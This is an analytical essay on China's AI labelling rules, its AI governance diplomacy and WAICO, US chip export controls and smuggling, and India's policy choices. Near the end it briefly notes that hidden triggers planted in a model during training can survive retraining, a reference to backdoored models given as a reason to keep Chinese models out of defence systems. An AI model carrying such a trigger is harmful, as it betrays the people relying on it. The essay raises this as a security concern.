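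In March 2025 the regulator followed with labelling rules, which took effect that September. According to Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI generated content* (2025), companies that provide or distribute AI-generated content have to add explicit labels that users can see or hear and implicit labels in the file's data. A spokesperson for the regulator told China Daily (2025) that the rules would help people tell authentic content from synthetic and clarify service providers' responsibilities. The rules probably also make it easier for the authorities to trace content to its source.

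Kewalramani's writing on AI regulation is mostly brief. In May 2025, in the Tracking People's Daily edition *Xi Meets Leaders of Colombia & Chile*, he called the education ministry's new guideline on generative AI in schools "really interesting" because it set out different scenarios for students, teachers and administrators. He left the details to a colleague, who was translating a summary. The same edition covers the State Council's 2025 legislative plan. The bills he lists include a financial law and a revision of the prison law, but no AI law.

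AI Plus revived the idea three months later by calling for progress on AI legislation, as Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* notes. In his edition on AI Plus, Kewalramani lists, without comment, a draft amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that legislators were about to review. They passed it that October, with a new article that supports AI research and calls for ethical rules and risk monitoring. The article covers both development and security but leaves most of the detail to regulators. In March 2026 Miao was still asking for a legal framework covering algorithms, data and applications, along with technical standards for testing algorithms and detecting deepfakes.

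### Which risks he takes up

Chinese officials use "security" for several dangers that have little in common. Kewalramani argues with Miao about only one of them, employment. He translates the passage on value infiltration and cognitive manipulation without comment, although similar worries are behind the content rules.

He also doesn't discuss social stability, which Miao raises by quoting Xi. This omission is more surprising, because Kewalramani has long complained that outsiders underrate how much China's leaders worry about stability, and mass layoffs would obviously threaten it. Sheehan does connect the two, writing that the Party is also worried about public anxiety over AI and jobs.

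Neither Xi nor Miao describes an AI system escaping human control, and Kewalramani does not raise the subject. In Miao's drills, the threat is people attacking or misusing an AI system. Chinese leaders were already asking for "controllable" AI in 2018, years before ChatGPT, so the word alone is weak evidence that they have loss of human control in mind. Wagner and Zhou think it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the Politburo discussed such risks in 2025, because Chinese standards bodies and national security experts increasingly refer to advanced risks, including existential ones. The technical standards are probably a better guide than the theory page to how seriously Beijing takes the danger.

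## China's AI diplomacy, chip controls and India's choices

In July 2026, Xi spoke in Shanghai about AI slipping out of control, with foreign heads of government in the audience. By then Beijing had spent almost three years telling other states how the world should govern AI, and had moved from a list of principles to an organisation with members. Kewalramani followed parts of this in his newsletter, mostly by translating. The arguments about what India should do come from his colleagues at Takshashila.

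### From principles to an organisation

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of loans and construction abroad. He supported a bigger say for developing countries and a governing institution under the United Nations. He also wanted governments to respect each other's sovereignty over AI, and to oppose exclusive blocs and the use of technological monopolies to hold others back. The United States had broadened its chip controls the day before, so his audience could easily tell that he was criticising Washington.

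Premier Li Qiang went further on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in the city. *Nation helps to boost AI development, governance* (Cao, 2025) presents the proposal as a follow-up to Xi's initiative. Donald Trump had unveiled plans to slash regulation a few days earlier. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, according to *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (Sobhan, 2025). That month Beijing also released its Global AI Governance Action Plan. In Fudan University's summary, the plan called on all parties to develop AI for good, keep it safe and controllable, and make it fair and inclusive. Hardly any government would object to these aims or have to change its behaviour to meet them.

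That September, Li took a more practical offer to the United Nations in New York. Kewalramani included "New AI+ Cooperation Initiative" in the title of his 25 September 2025 edition of *Tracking People's Daily*. The initiative is the foreign counterpart of AI Plus at home. *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025), the official text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, ties AI to the UN's 2030 development goals and calls for its deep integration into economies and societies. The World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based organisation, gives the example of 5,300 hectares of precision farming in Mozambique that rely on drones and BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system.

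*Guo Jiping Article Defines Contours of the Handshake Xi is Offering Trump*, the 13 May 2026 edition of Kewalramani's Tracking People's Daily, includes his translation of a China–Tajikistan joint statement that shows how such offers reach a small neighbour. China offers advanced digital technology, training and cooperation on an AI centre in Dushanbe. Tajikistan praises the planned World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as a practical step and supports Beijing's positions on Taiwan, Xinjiang, Hong Kong and Tibet. Kewalramani adds no comment to the AI paragraph. Tajikistan has long accepted the one-China principle, so its statement on Taiwan shouldn't be read as something given in return for the technology. Its support for WAICO was one item in a much larger package and is weak evidence of what Tajik officials think of China's ideas on AI.

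Xi gave the keynote at the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026, his first appearance there. According to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), he promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years. If a hundred countries shared these equally, each would get ten places a year. He also promised AI application centres with six regional groupings and access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system.

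In the same speech, he asked governments to coordinate their AI strategies, rules and technical standards, and to join China in opposing the "overstretching" of national security in AI. The last request is a complaint about US controls. A government that agreed to it would also find it harder to justify restricting Chinese technology.

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO. According to DW, twelve of them are in Asia and ten in Africa, and the rest include Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia, Belarus and Russia. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Fortune (2026) that WAICO could be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains that Washington launched in late 2025. India joined Pax Silica in February 2026.

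The speech also said more that was new about safety than the official English account suggests. In DigiChina's forum on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that it contains Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically. She is not sure he meant the term as safety researchers do, because it has several uses in Chinese policy. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group connects the change to the progress of Chinese models. She argues that a government that wants to lead on AI governance has to engage with the worries that other countries share.

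Both readings are compatible with Kewalramani's general warning that Chinese leaders often address two audiences at once. The People's Daily did this openly on 17 August 2026, when, according to the China Media Project, its front page carried matching columns, one on what AI policy had done for people in China and the other on what China was giving the world.

It is still unclear how much WAICO will help China gain discourse power. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, in the same DigiChina forum, notes that Beijing's earlier technology governance bodies have not been particularly successful. She finds this offer more attractive than most, because many developing countries can't afford frontier US models and don't want to follow rules that others wrote. But she wants to see a broader range of members before she is convinced. If Kewalramani is right that values spread only with hard power behind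 them, WAICO's influence will depend more on the models and equipment China can supply than on the wording of its principles.

### A Belt and Road for AI

Pranay Kotasthane, Takshashila's deputy director, is more dismissive of WAICO. Kotasthane (2026), in *China Touts AI Clout, But Its Openness Won’t Last*, published on 23 July, calls it the Belt and Road Initiative for AI because China created it, hosts it and filled it with countries already in its "strategic ecosystem". The comparison fits Belarus and Cuba well, but it fits Brazil less well because Brazil declined to join the Belt and Road Initiative in 2024. It also works better for Chinese chips and data centres than for Chinese models, since an engineer can download an open-weight model without owing anything, unlike a country that borrows for a port and repays the loan for decades.

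Kotasthane accepts that Chinese models are cheap and not far behind the best American ones, which makes Xi's talk of openness credible for now. He doubts the openness will last. Beijing had recently issued three decrees restricting investment abroad, and he thinks a Chinese company wanting to process rare earths in India would probably not get permission. Openness suits a country that is catching up, and he expects its appeal to fade as AI becomes critical infrastructure. He also thinks open-weight models threaten the Party's control over how it is portrayed, because someone who runs one outside China can get answers about Tiananmen Square that the domestic version blocks.

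He then predicted that, before 1 January 2028, the Party would impose export controls on China's frontier open-weight models through licences, delayed releases, size limits or restrictions on use.

Beijing moved in this direction in less than three months. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026, two ministries published a draft that would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict another 26. ChinaTechNews, in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), counts 23 of these technologies as related to AI, including large language models, agents and computing clusters. On 22 October, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two Chinese AI companies, had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas.

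Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concluded that Beijing was not stopping the outflow but making clear that it could. Two of Kotasthane's colleagues seem to agree, judging by their headlines on the Takshashila Institution's *Artificial Intelligence* page. Bharath Reddy called the order "a switch, not a wall", and Arindam Goswami advised readers to "ignore the list, watch the registration requirement".

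If the final rules make labs register or get a licence before releasing frontier weights, Kotasthane will have been right more than a year in advance. His explanation is harder to confirm. Chinese models had long been answering awkward questions abroad without Beijing stopping their release, so censorship doesn't explain the timing very well. In July, Arcesati wondered whether talk of restrictions came from safety concerns or from fear of leaking know-how. Schaefer adds that frontier models are so expensive to train that Chinese companies may want to close them to earn more revenue, whatever the government decides.

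The state-affiliated account said that the draft's controls would not cover foreigners' access to Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Beijing would, however, supervise the kind of access that Kotasthane recommends, in which Indians download the weights and run them locally so that they never have to deal with a Chinese company.

### Does denying chips still deny AI?

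American export controls are meant to work as a chain: deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and it will lack computing power, and therefore AI capability. In an April 2026 issue brief, Kotasthane (2026), in *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?*, argues that the last link has broken. (GPUs are the processors that do most AI computing.)

He concedes that the controls have held back China's chipmaking. SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, is stuck at the 7-nanometre generation because it lacks the most advanced lithography machines, while Taiwan's TSMC has moved to 3 nanometres and beyond. He thinks the controls may have gained the United States two or three years in chipmaking. But DeepSeek and Kimi still emerged as competitive models. On his account, Chinese companies made up for weaker chips with plentiful energy, more efficient model designs and a large engineering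 workforce. He therefore sees some sense in continuing to restrict the lithography machines, but not in restricting chips.

Newer evidence supports his view. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 alarmed policymakers in Washington in July 2026, and companies have run DeepSeek's models on Huawei's Ascend chips. Chinese companies can clearly build very good models and run at least some of them on domestic hardware. But running a model is less demanding than training one, so the use of Huawei chips is weaker evidence than it first appears.

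The larger problem with the argument is that China never fully lost access to the chips. Kotasthane writes in his own notes that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on hardware equivalent to Nvidia's H800, which Washington did not restrict until October 2023. According to a January 2026 Takshashila Institution blog post, a US House committee found that Nvidia gave DeepSeek extensive technical help. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) reported in a March 2025 analysis that TSMC had made over two million Ascend 910B dies for Huawei, which used shell companies to get around the controls.

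Smuggling seems to have continued on a large scale. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Kotasthane gives about the same figure for the capacity of all India's data centres. Chinese labs have also used computing power in Southeast Asia (Hindustan Times, *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, 2026). In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict such remote access (Kurland, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, 2026).

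So the weak link may come earlier than Kotasthane thinks. Chinese labs had a good deal of American computing power, so their success doesn't show what they could have done without it. His policy conclusion might still hold, because controls that smugglers can evade on such a scale aren't worth much either. But that would be an argument about enforcement, and the new rule will test it better than DeepSeek did.

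The number of chips China has also seems to matter. Kotasthane himself thinks a shortage of computing power quite likely constrains at least some Chinese AI companies. Clever model design can stretch a limited supply of chips, but a rival with more chips can adopt the same designs.

A country can have excellent models and still lack the computing power to serve as many users or run as many experiments as its rival. How much this matters depends on what AI is used for. Kotasthane treats AI as a general-purpose technology whose value comes from spreading it through the economy, and expects any lead at the frontier to be brief. The Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, as central to the American debate. If AI does improve itself this way, an advantage in computing power could compound. The January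 blog post assumed that gains from scaling were levelling off, but progress since then is evidence against that.

The brief is right that the controls failed to keep China out of the top tier of AI, but it has not shown that denying China chips no longer matters.

### India's options

Kewalramani does not appear to have published a position on DeepSeek, chip controls or any of the choices below. The Takshashila Institution lists 2025 quotations from him in CNN and the Washington Post but doesn't give their subject, so they can't count as evidence of his views on AI. He is also not among the eight people on the institution's AI team. Takshashila's advice to India represents the views of Kotasthane and the others who signed it.

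If India joined WAICO, it would have a say in standards that other developing countries may adopt, and could object from inside when Beijing tried to write its own preferences into them. But its membership would also give the organisation the credibility of having a large democracy on board, and India might find it awkward to explain its exclusion of Huawei from 5G networks to a body hosted by China, which campaigns against "overstretching" national security. Kotasthane does not say outright whether India should join, though his description of WAICO hardly encourages it. If India stayed out, it would still be involved in Chinese AI diplomacy through BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, as it belongs to both and Xi has promised an AI centre with each.

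Staying out of WAICO seems the better choice for now. India can discuss standards in the United Nations and those two groupings, and could still join later if the membership broadens and the rules turn out to matter.

Kotasthane advises India to use Chinese open-weight models wherever they are useful, keep Huawei's chips out of its AI infrastructure, and resist any coalition that wants to restrict the release of open models. A business can run a Chinese model on its own machines and retrain it to remove censorship. He makes an exception for defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure, because nobody can audit the original training data and some hidden triggers planted during training can survive retraining. In October 2026 Washington imposed a much broader restriction, ordering federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products and services, a move China's commerce ministry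 condemned, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

Kotasthane's exception seems sensible, but his July forecast reveals a gap in his April brief. In April he argued that India would get open models whether China built them on American or Chinese hardware. By July he expected Beijing to restrict the best of them. Indian companies can keep the models they have already downloaded, but these will quickly become outdated. India would do well to treat Chinese weights as a useful supply that could end, and to avoid building anything that depends on the next release.

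American chips are the best available, and Indian engineers already know CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Kotasthane worries about whether India can count on getting them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped India's imports at the equivalent of 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027. The Trump administration repealed it that May, partly because it would have damaged relations with countries like India, according to the Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*.

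American models carry a similar risk. PSUWatch's *US AI export controls wake up call for India* reports that Abhay Karandikar of NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, called for technological self-reliance when Anthropic took its latest models offline to comply with new US export controls.

Kotasthane would use India's membership of Pax Silica to negotiate guaranteed access to chips, cloud computing and models. He points out that membership alone guarantees neither volumes nor prices. He would also fund open-source software that lets programs move between different makers' chips, which costs much less than a chip factory. He is cautious about supporting the US denial strategy, since its success would leave India with one supplier and little bargaining power. But India has no say over American controls, and publicly opposing them could reduce goodwill towards it in the negotiations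 he recommends.

Kotasthane considers building everything at home neither achievable nor desirable, even though it would avoid these dependencies. India has about a fifth of the world's chip designers, but foreign companies own most of what they design. Its first commercial chip factory, at Dholera in Gujarat, should start up in late 2028 and then need another year or two to improve its output. Electricity is another constraint.

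He would limit self-reliance to military AI, intelligence analysis and critical infrastructure, and pursue it mostly by adapting reliable open models on computers that India controls. In March 2026, the Indian company Sarvam AI released a model with 105 billion parameters, which it trained from scratch in India with a focus on the country's ten most-spoken languages. The model is less capable than frontier models, but it may be good enough for government services in Tamil or Marathi. For defence, a model built from scratch also has an advantage over an adapted foreign one, because its developers know what went into the training data.
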